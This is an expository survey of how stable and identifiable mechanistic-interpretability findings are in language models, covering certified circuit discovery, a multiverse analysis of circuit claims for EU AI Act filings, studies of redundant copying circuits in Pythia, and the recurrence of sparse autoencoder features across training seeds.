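Dropping edges whose effects vary with the sample can make a circuit match the full model less closely. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that the scores of 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges on the indirect-object task changed sign across ten samples, so the same edge seemed to help in some samples and hurt in others. They used a bootstrap to filter out edges with inconsistent scores. On their validation data, this improved the circuits by a measure that rewards edges which help performance. But it also more than doubled the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, from 0.041 to 0.097, which suggests that an edge with an inconsistent effect may still be part of what the model does.

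*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a mathematical guarantee. Its method can wrap around any discovery algorithm. For edges, it works as follows.

1. Delete each prompt in the dataset at random with probability $p$, and run the discovery algorithm on whatever remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge makes it into the circuit.
3. Keep an edge if the evidence shows that its true rate of inclusion is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 90%. Rule it out if its rate of exclusion is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which in practice leaves it out of the circuit.

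The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions of prompts, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

The formula holds because a random subsample misses all $r$ changed prompts with probability $p^r$, and in those cases the change cannot affect the result. An edge's share of the votes can therefore move by at most $1 - p^r$. For the indirect-object task, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$. With nine changed prompts, $0.95^9$ is 0.63, so an edge with over 90% of the votes keeps at least 53%. With ten, its share could drop just below half, so the guarantee covers at most nine changes. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates the vote shares from a finite number of runs.

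The theorem as stated says that every decision to keep or exclude an edge stays the same, but the proof shows only that the majority will not flip. An edge that fell from 90% to 53% would still have a majority, but a new run of the method on the altered dataset would abstain and leave it out. The new circuit could therefore be smaller than the old one, although it could not contain an edge that the first run had certified as out.

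The guarantee of nine changes is too small to cover a typical bootstrap resample. Resampling 100 prompts, the number used here for each language task, omits about 37 of them and fills their places with duplicates, which amounts to about 37 changes. For greater-than, raising $p$ to 0.99 gave a guarantee of 50 changes, which does cover a typical resample. A fresh dataset could differ in all 100 prompts, and even the largest guarantee, 59 changes, would not cover that.

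The larger guarantees also come from very little data. When $p$ is 0.99, each run uses an average of one prompt out of 100, and 37% of subsamples should contain none. An edge could not get 90% of the votes if those empty runs returned no edges, so the result depends on how the software handles an empty dataset. Anani and colleagues note that heavy deletion can leave the discovery algorithm with too little data. In their experiments on image models, large guarantees reduced accuracy with 50 images per category but not with 1,000.

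Storing the scores for each input and averaging them over different subsamples avoids rerunning the whole analysis each time. On an image model, this reduced the computing time for 1,000 repetitions from 1,000 times that of a single run to about 2.4 times.

The certified circuits for GPT-2 small gave the right answer on every ordinary test prompt. They were also smaller than the best circuits from plain EAP-IG, with 13% of all edges instead of 30% on the indirect-object task and 1% instead of 4% on the greater-than task. But 13% is about 4,200 edges, about 200 times as many as in the GPT-2 small circuit that Méloux and colleagues found unstable. Certification therefore does not show that a circuit small enough for a person to read can be both accurate and stable. The guarantee also assumes a fixed scoring method, type of ablation and cut-off, so a certified circuit may still change when an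 analyst changes any of them.

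## A multiverse analysis of circuit discovery

Two circuits can share few edges and still lead an analyst to describe the model in the same way. In August 2026, Mahale, an independent researcher, tested whether this happens by varying seven analytic choices together and comparing the resulting statements about the model. The EU's AI Act, which motivated the study, requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, and a circuit is one kind of evidence they might offer. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation.

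### What the Act asks for

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, a provider must draw up technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and make it clear enough for the authorities to judge whether the system complies. *Annex IV* lists the contents, including the "general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the technical measures that help deployers (the organisations using the system) interpret its outputs. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available.

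None of these provisions mentions circuits. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic through its inputs, its training and what it optimises for, without analysing its attention heads. Providers could also use circuit evidence, and the study shows what might happen if they did.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. But Article 86 puts that duty on the deployer, who must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a loan would learn little from hearing which layers of a network were involved.

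Nobody has to file anything yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. At least until the same regulation amended it, *Article 43* had providers assess their own systems, with no outside body involved, for every Annex III category except biometrics. A provider's file could therefore contain an unreliable circuit claim that no outsider reads before the product is on sale.

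Mahale has a stake in circuit analysis because his own toolkit, Glassbox, uses it to generate an Annex IV report. In an online post, he presents Glassbox as something a bank's staff could use to audit a credit model under the Act. The study's results are unfavorable to Glassbox, so his stake gives little reason to doubt them.

### The grid and the claim rule

The analysis uses GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task, as Wang and colleagues did for their original circuit. Mahale took every option on the seven axes from a published implementation. The axes include the evaluation metric, the type of ablation and the seed, which here selects the prompts and has five values. Crossing the options gave 15,840 specifications. He committed a timestamped plan to a public repository before the main run.

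A threshold rule sets the circuit size in each specification, so size is not one of the axes. The resulting circuits have ten different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 edges.

Fixed code then uses each circuit's size and location in the model to produce a short statement suitable for Annex IV, such as "early layers, distributed". The same circuit always gets the same statement, which would not be guaranteed if a language model wrote them, so any disagreement between statements must come from the circuits. But the statements are much cruder than what a researcher would write after studying a circuit by hand.

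Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. The most common claim came from 41.1% of these, and two of them picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. One of the two most common claims pointed to the model's early layers and the other to its late layers, so the disagreement is not just between neighbouring categories.

Mahale then looked for a single choice that a standards body could specify. The metric had the strongest influence, but the flip rate was still 59.4% when the metric was held constant. The seed had little effect. This can be consistent with Méloux and colleagues' finding that resampling the prompts changed many of the edges. A claim about layers may still hold after many edges change, as long as the new edges are in the same part of the model.

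The main figure, 73.2%, has a narrow 95% confidence interval of 72.5% to 73.8%. The interval describes how precisely Mahale measured disagreement within this grid and does not apply to other models or tasks. The 73.2% is also not the chance that two real analysts would disagree, because they would not pick their settings at random from the 7,561 possibilities. Two analysts who made no choices and kept the software's defaults, for example, would always agree.

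### How much depends on circuit size

The results look considerably different when Mahale breaks them down by size. The table compares circuits from the grid with random circuits of the same size, applying the same claim rule to both.

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
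| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

No row comes near 73% for the discovered circuits. Across all pairs of equal size the flip rate is 27.5%. (It is 27.1% in a version that also removes size from the wording of the claim, still above the limit Mahale had registered in advance.) The rest of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. From the counts in the table, only 20.6% of all pairs match in size. For the total to come out at 73.2%, the other 79.4% must disagree about 85% of the time:

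$$0.206 \times 0.275 + 0.794 \times 0.850 \approx 0.732.$$

Some of that 85% arises because the claim includes a size class, so two circuits in the same layers can count as a disagreement because one is much bigger. Such circuits might not conflict, since a circuit of 10 edges could lie entirely inside one of 10,000.

Differences in circuit size also explain most of the study's low median Jaccard index between circuits, which was 4%. By the table's counts, about 47% of all pairs are so unequal in size that their index could not exceed 4% however much they overlapped, so a median close to 4% was nearly guaranteed.

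The 27.5% figure averages very different cases. Nearly nine in ten of the equal-size pairs are either two 10-edge circuits, which disagree 45% of the time, or two 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagree. Weighting the ten sizes equally raises the average to 39%. Between 50 and 2,000 edges, the flip rate is at least 42%. For a circuit of a few hundred edges, the row for that size is a better guide to stability than either headline figure.

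Pooling also reversed the comparison with random circuits. With all sizes together, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones, which would count heavily against circuit discovery. The large random circuits cause this reversal. A thousand randomly chosen edges are spread over the whole model in much the same way every time, so the rule always returns the same statement. Circuits of 1,000 edges or more make up 45% of the pool. If the random set has the same mix of sizes, a fifth of its pairs consist of two large circuits, and those pairs all agree.

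Among circuits of equal size, the random ones have an average flip rate of about 42% with the same weighting, compared with 27.5% for the discovered ones. This advantage comes from the small circuits. At 10 edges, discovery reduces the flip rate from 73% to 45%, so the methods pick up something about the model that persists when the settings change. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits are still more stable, because they average out over the layers, while a discovered circuit favours one part of the model, and which part depends on the settings.

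### What the discarded specifications could change

More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no claim. One cause was that one of the library's seven documented discovery objectives (quantities it can use to score edges) does not run on the library's own standard task. Mahale had fixed the threshold rule in advance and repaired none of the failures. That protects against tinkering, but it leaves some metrics with many more specifications that produced a claim, and those metrics have more influence on the pooled flip rate.

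The 8,279 missing specifications could have raised or lowered the flip rate substantially. But even if all of them had agreed with the most common claim, its share would have risen from 41% to 72%, still below the 80% that Mahale requires at the loosest tolerance he considers.

He also calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because the library lacks at least one defensible method, optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that damages the model least. But adding this method would lower the flip rate if its circuits mostly supported the majority claim.

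### Are the specifications equivalent?

Del Giudice and Gangestad would ask whether all these specifications estimate the same thing. Those that use different metrics probably don't. Suppose an edge raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount. It makes "Mary" more probable relative to every word except "John", but leaves the logit difference between the two names unchanged. A search that uses the logit difference will drop the edge, while one that uses a metric covering the whole vocabulary will include it. Both results will be correct for the quantity being measured. Miller and colleagues made a similar argument about ablation.

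On that view, part of the 73.2% comes from analyses addressing different questions, rather than from unstable answers to the same question. Holding the metric constant removes 13.8 points. Also holding the type of ablation constant should remove more, but the effects of six axes would have to be very uneven for the remaining disagreement to vanish.

The objection is weaker against the question Mahale asked. Someone reading "early layers, distributed" in a technical file can't see which metric or ablation type was used, and the Act prescribes neither. If both analyses are defensible, either could end up in the file, and the reader's understanding of the system would depend on which one did. The grid is less suited to deciding whether GPT-2 small has a stable mechanism for this task, because that would require a narrower set of equivalent specifications.

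The claim rule is harder to defend. Mahale devised it himself, and a rule with fewer categories would have produced fewer flips. It also assigns each circuit one location when there may be several. In Wang and colleagues' account, early heads detect the repeated name and late heads copy the other name to the output. The rule might label a 10-edge circuit "early" if it caught mainly the first step and "late" if it caught mainly the last, although both circuits would be fragments of the same algorithm. Two analysts who wrote that the model drops the repeated name and outputs the other would agree, whichever layers their circuits covered. This can't fully explain the flips, since the circuits also tended to get different examples right, but it means the flip rate applies to claims about location and size, not to every claim an analyst could draw from a circuit.

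The study also covers only one model and one task, and has one author. Mahale considers this the limitation most likely to change the number, but does not guess in which direction, because a larger model leaves more room for both location and size to vary. He registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from a different family, with 924 cells (batches of specifications) to the original's 1,320. He published the criteria for success and failure before any of it ran. The published study contains no results from the replication, and a second task exists only as a design. For now the exact percentages apply only to GPT-2 small and sentences about Mary and John. The lesson about pooling should apply to any multiverse in which the specifications return objects of different sizes.

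### The filing rule

Mahale proposes a test that a provider would run before putting a circuit claim in a file.

1. Declare the specifications that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the code that turns a circuit into a claim.
3. Compute the flip rate $F$ and the modal share $\pi^*$.
4. File the claim at tolerance $\alpha$ only if $\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$.
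5. Report both numbers, along with the discard rate for each option and a breakdown of any pooled figure.

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the specifications must agree. For GPT-2 small, 41.1% agree on the claim, so it would need a tolerance of 59%. Fixing the circuit size in advance doesn't help much. Each size below 5,000 edges produced at most four different claims, and with four claims, the most common one can't reach 80% if the flip rate is above 35%. Seven of the ten sizes exceed that rate and therefore fail. Circuits of 20 edges are borderline, and those of 5,000 and 10,000 edges pass because all their specifications agree.

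For Mahale, the rule's main attraction is that a regulator would not have to decide which analysis is correct. The regulator would still have to decide which analyses belong on the list, as a hypothetical case shows. A company runs 200 specifications and 150 of them (75%) point to the late layers, so the claim fails at a tolerance of 20%. Forty of the 200 use zero ablation, and 30 of those 40 disagree with the majority. The company leaves zero ablation out, making the defensible argument that zeroing a component disturbs the model too much to be informative. Now 140 of 160 (87.5%) agree and the claim passes, although the model has not changed. The regulator has to judge whether zero ablation belonged on the list, which is the kind of dispute Auspurg had with Ganslmeier and Vlandas. The rule does at least make the list public, so that others can object to it.

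A bigger gap in the rule is that random circuits can pass it. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains 31% of all the edges in GPT-2 small, and all 2,067 specifications of that size gave the same statement, as did the random circuits. A provider could therefore skip discovery, pick 10,000 edges at random, and meet the rule at any tolerance, including zero. Yu and Kumbier test prediction before stability to guard against cases like this. Mahale ran random circuits, but his five steps do not require a provider to do the same. A sixth step could require the claim to be clearly more stable than one from random circuits of equal size. In this study, the 5,000- and 10,000-edge circuits would fail that step, although they are the only ones certain to pass the current rule.

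## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Defenders of circuit research have a good explanation for why discovery algorithms return different edges when the prompts or settings change. A language model may contain many subsets of edges that can each perform a task, and an algorithm that looks for a small circuit returns only one of them. Two analysts could therefore report lists of edges with little overlap and both be right about how the model works, just as two accurate summaries of a book can have few sentences in common.

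### When several explanations fit perfectly

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Suppose $y = (a+b)x$ and we know from the data that $a+b = 5$. Then $a=1, b=4$ fits as well as $a=2, b=3$, so no amount of data can determine $a$ or $b$. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks have the same problem.

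Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, so it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. When they ran each circuit by itself, 85 performed the task perfectly. They looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of 536 per circuit.

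They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could be carrying out the steps of each. To test a match, they gave a neuron the value it has on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 ways to map them onto the network.

One neuron in another of their XOR networks is an example of this. It is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. If the analyst counts activity above 0.32 as "on", the neuron computes NOR (on only when both inputs are 0). It computes NAND (off only when both inputs are 1) if the analyst sets the threshold at about zero instead. The rest of the circuit has a consistent interpretation either way. XOR has only four possible inputs and the analyst has already seen them all,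 so more data can't help the analyst choose between the two interpretations.

With enough prompts, an analyst will overcome sampling noise and rank even two very similar edges correctly. But when a circuit is not identifiable, more prompts may only make a given algorithm return the same circuit every time, while other circuits still fit equally well. This consistency can hide the problem, so to detect it analysts have to look for alternatives, for instance by changing the algorithm or the order in which it tests edges.

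The counts overstate the disagreement, because some interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. In the network with the NOR-or-NAND neuron, two interpretations disagree only about whether a later neuron computes OR or copies its first input. OR and copying would give different outputs only if NAND were off while NOR was on, which is impossible. But the choice between NOR and NAND is a real disagreement, because they give different values whenever exactly one input is 1.

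Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

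Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants to predict a model's mistakes can use any circuit that predicts them, but one who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know about every way the model could carry it out.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target.

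They deliberately varied only how common the words were. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text, used only lowercase words, and gave each band the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew on all four bands and favoured common words. With three samples of words per condition, this gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

They used an algorithm called ACDC, which tests the edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt and permanently deletes the edge if the model's output hardly changes. If either of two edges is sufficient, ACDC may delete the first one it tests and then have to keep the other. A small change in the prompts can therefore affect which edge it keeps.

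In the four larger models, every circuit had at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Deleting a circuit's edges left the model with at most one correct answer in 225, so the remaining edges apparently contained no second complete circuit.

The circuits still looked different. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. But circuits from the same band had an index of only 0.39, so most of the difference was not due to word frequency.

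Bayat Makou and colleagues first tested whether circuits found with words from one frequency band worked on the others. If the model had a special mechanism for rare words, a circuit found with rare words should do worse on common ones. On average, accuracy was only two or three percentage points lower on other bands than on a circuit's own, but some differences were larger. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands got 72% right on the rarer words, compared with about 83% for circuits found with those words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits have more edges and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

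In a related test, they started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges "specific" to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 on the others. In all five models, the gain on the band the edges were meant to be specific to equals the gap between the common edges and the full circuit. This suggests that the added edges were everything else in the circuit, including edges found in three or four of the five conditions. The result is less impressive for that reason, since edges shared that widely would be expected to help on other bands.

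### The shared core

The study's 99% figure is for a core of edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this core recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A stricter core, with only the edges found in all five conditions, retains 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. However, the rest of a circuit gets almost nothing right without this stricter core.

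The strict core contains the parts researchers would expect in a copying mechanism, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with this attention pattern are in the strict core. The looser core varies somewhat between bands. In that model, the versions for two different bands have an average Jaccard index of 0.66.

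Repeated extractions within one band also differed. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three. Yet circuits did about as well on test prompts from another sample as on those from their own, with an accuracy ratio between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model. Across the five models, 57% to 82% of the strict core's edges recurred in all three extractions, compared with 1% or 2% of the edges found in only one condition. A single extraction can't show which edges will recur, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

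They also repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement. The circuits again worked well on other bands, and the looser core recovered an average of 99.6% to 103.8% of their accuracy.

### Swapped activations, a positive control and small effects

In another test, which did not involve circuits, the team copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into a prompt with words from another band, then checked whether the model produced the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts used words from the same band.

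But the swaps worked best late in the model, at layer 21 of 24 in the largest one. By that point the residual stream probably already contains the answer. If so, a successful swap shows that the model stores its answer in the same format for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

To check whether the tests could detect a difference, the team trained ten small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer destroyed the ability to copy but not the ability to answer from the table, and ablating the MLP layers did the opposite.

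In these six models, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. The tests can therefore detect mechanisms as different as copying and table lookup, but they might miss the difference between two variants of the same copying algorithm.

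The transfer test could also miss small effects. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting a home-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. It found an advantage in every model, ranging from 1.6 to 2.9 points. The team suspects that the ablation method caused this, because the advantage vanished when they replaced the missing signals with zero. But under zero ablation, circuits in the three largest models got almost nothing right, which left little to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models grew to 5 to 7 points, though it was noisier and not statistically significant. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible. The study also did not test whether bands use the same edges at different token positions, or different features inside the same component.

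### Keeping an edge or keeping everything a component sends

A circuit can appear far more accurate if the test keeps connections (edges) that the circuit does not include. For example, an attention head may send its output to hundreds of later components, while the circuit includes only two of those edges. An edge-level test keeps those two and corrupts the rest, whereas a source-level test keeps them all because the head is part of the circuit.

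The strict core in the largest model had an accuracy of 12% in the edge-level test and 97% in the source-level test, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level tests.

Two circuits might both score 97% at source level because of edges that neither of them lists, so their matching scores are weak evidence that the listed edges perform the same function. A source-level test is still appropriate for a claim about components, such as that 26 particular heads identify the indirect object, but it is too lenient for a claim about particular connections.

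### Circuits that fail on different prompts

Mahale addressed the objection that his circuits might all work the same way. He compared which prompts each circuit got right, using agreement measures from Bayat Makou and colleagues. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, so the conflicting statements drawn from them are not different descriptions of one mechanism.

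The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copy a random word | Name the indirect object |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Discovery method | ACDC, which tests edges one after another | Attribution methods, which score all the edges and keep the highest |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of words | Seven analytic choices |
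| Typical circuit size | About 390 to 4,000 edges | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the full model's (four larger models) | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 78% to 93% (four larger models) | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands | 0.015 |

The last row is hard to explain on either view. Circuits from the same band, which Bayat Makou and colleagues consider equivalent, also had a kappa near zero. It would be odd if they had less in common than circuits from different bands. One possible explanation is that the same-band circuits came from different samples and were scored on different test prompts, which would push kappa towards zero however similar the circuits were.

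Mahale's figure may have the same problem, since his paper does not state whether the two circuits in a pair were tested on the same prompts. His seeds select the prompts, and only about one pair in ten shares both a seed and a prompt variant. If the other nine were compared on unrelated prompts, a kappa of 0.15 among the matching pairs would average out to roughly 0.015 across all pairs.

Many of his circuits also can't do the task. A third of them have only ten edges, and circuits of that size chose the right name out of two about 51% of the time, which is roughly chance, so a kappa near zero between such circuits isn't evidence of two mechanisms.

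The discovery method may partly explain this. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, from the family of methods that Mahale used. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits reached only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges reached 79% to 99%. EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the highest-ranked edges may not connect into a working path.

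Low accuracy can't fully explain the low agreement between circuits, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%. When errors are that rare, kappa is erratic for any one pair of circuits, but averaging over many pairs reduces the noise. Mahale's accurate circuits therefore probably made largely unrelated errors, provided that he scored them on the same prompts.

Two circuits could make unrelated errors and still share a mechanism, because some errors may come from the ablation. For instance, a signal from a corrupted prompt might happen to favour the wrong name. Mahale's specifications include seven types of ablation, and the same edges could fail on different prompts under two of them. Mahale does not report the kappa of a circuit with itself under different ablations, which would be a useful baseline. Without it, we can't conclude from a kappa of 0.015 that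 the mechanisms differ.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that working circuits can largely replace one another when the method and settings stay the same. Mahale also changed the settings, but many of his circuits did not work. Neither study shows whether working circuits found under different settings are equivalent.

### An experiment that could decide

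Researchers could answer that question with one model and one task. Pythia-160m would be a natural choice because it was one of the five models in the copying study and Mahale already plans to search it for indirect-object circuits.

1. Run the full range of settings, and add ACDC as a discovery method. Keep only circuits that retain, say, 90% of the full model's accuracy in an edge-level test on held-out prompts.
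2. Score all of these circuits on the same prompts under the same ablation. Include prompts hard enough to produce plenty of errors, and compare logit differences as well as right and wrong answers.
3. Score each circuit again with different corrupted prompts. Its agreement with itself shows how much agreement to expect from two equivalent circuits.
4. Test whether the edges shared by most of the circuits can do the task without the rest.
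5. For pairs of circuits, delete from the full model the edges found only in the first circuit, then those found only in the second, then both sets.

If two circuits agree with each other about as much as each agrees with itself when the analysis is repeated, and the shared edges are enough for the task, the circuits are probably versions of one mechanism. If they agree much less and the unshared edges are also necessary for the task, different mechanisms are more likely.

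The deletions would help distinguish redundancy in the model from arbitrary choices by the algorithm. If the model still performs the task with either set of unshared edges deleted but fails with both deleted, it has two routes for the same job. If it still performs the task with both deleted, those edges were probably incidental. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the models contain independent routes, and that finding out would require ablating several circuits. The experiment should also include a model with two known mechanisms, as theirs did, to show that the tests can detect a difference.

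### What an analyst may claim

If a circuit from a single run reproduces the model's answers on new prompts, the analyst can claim that some subset of edges is sufficient for the task under the stated ablation. If the test was source-level, the analyst can claim only that the components are sufficient with all their outgoing edges intact.

To claim that a circuit is one of several equivalent ones, an analyst needs to find at least one other circuit that works and show that the two succeed and fail on the same prompts. Their results should match about as consistently as either circuit's results match its own when it is retested. Similar average accuracy is not enough, because two circuits can have the same average and fail on different prompts.

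To claim that different circuits share a core, researchers need to extract circuits repeatedly under every kind of change the claim covers. They should also show that the shared edges work by themselves and that the remaining edges fail without them. The copying study supports such a claim for changes in word frequency and in the sample of words, but it does not show that the core would survive a different discovery method or type of ablation.

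To show that a circuit is unique, an analyst must rule out every alternative. Méloux and colleagues checked every circuit in a network with six hidden neurons and found 85 that worked. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which gives $2^{32{,}491}$ possible subsets, far too many to check. Without a mathematical argument that no other subset would work, an analyst can claim to have found a circuit for the task, but not the only one.

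## Whether sparse autoencoder features recur across training runs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features starting from random weights, whereas researchers choose the parts of a circuit from heads and layers that already exist in the model. Two analysts who train SAEs on the same activations with the same settings can therefore get different sets of features, called dictionaries. The two main studies of this problem use the seed to vary only the SAE's initial weights, and keep the language model, the training text and the order of the text the same.

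### Matching the features of two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run has nothing to do with feature 12 in another. Researchers compare their directions instead. Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. The cosine similarity of two such vectors,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

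is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Analysts can then pair features in two ways. Best match pairs each feature in the first dictionary with its nearest neighbour in the second, even if several features share that neighbour. One-to-one matching uses each feature only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the first dictionary has separate features for "dog" and "puppy", and the second has one feature that is close to both. Best match pairs both with that feature, while one-to-one matching has to pair one of them with a different feature.

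One-to-one matching and best match give nearly the same results in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer one-to-one matching but report that best match would give essentially the same share of matched features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use best match, which takes less compute, and found that the two methods select sets of features with a Jaccard index of 0.98.

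Both studies count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. A match at this threshold is very unlikely to be luck, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. However, two features 40 degrees apart may still respond to somewhat different text.

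When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of features that recurred fell for every type of SAE they tested, but the types stayed in the same order of stability. So a finding that one type is more stable than another can hold even when the percentages change with the threshold. Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare, because the studies define a match differently. Gerasimov and colleagues check only the decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature is active, to pass the threshold, and both vectors must match the same feature in the other SAE.

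### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 42% of the features matched. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% matched. They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The curve they fitted to these results levels off above zero, which suggests that further runs would keep producing new features.

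Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token, here 64. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match and divided by 95. The average of this reappearance rate was about 0.75. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By that standard 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. (A comparison across layers in the same paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer, dictionary size and $k$.)

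Gerasimov and colleagues find one group of features that nearly always recur across training runs and another that nearly never do. They describe relatively few features as falling in between, but 38% belong to neither group. These remaining features must recur in roughly 60% of runs on average for the overall average to be 0.75, and many of them may fall just below the cut-off for "stable".

The type of SAE makes a large difference. The table shows some of the types that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on the same layer. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The standard type is trained with the $\lambda$ penalty. JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each feature, below which the feature counts as off. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

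| SAE type | Features active per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The standard SAE is by far the most consistent but the worst at reconstruction, so its stability counts for less under Yu and Kumbier's rule of testing prediction first. But greater consistency does not always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction in the table with a third as many unstable features, though it uses more features per token.

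Paulo and Belrose also found that standard SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, which helps explain why earlier researchers were less worried. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared three training objectives, all with the standard penalty. SAEs trained to rebuild the activations learned similar features from different seeds. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output did not, apparently because many sets of features can lead to the same output by different routes through the later layers. When the objective also required the SAE to preserve the activations in those later layers, the features were again similar across seeds.

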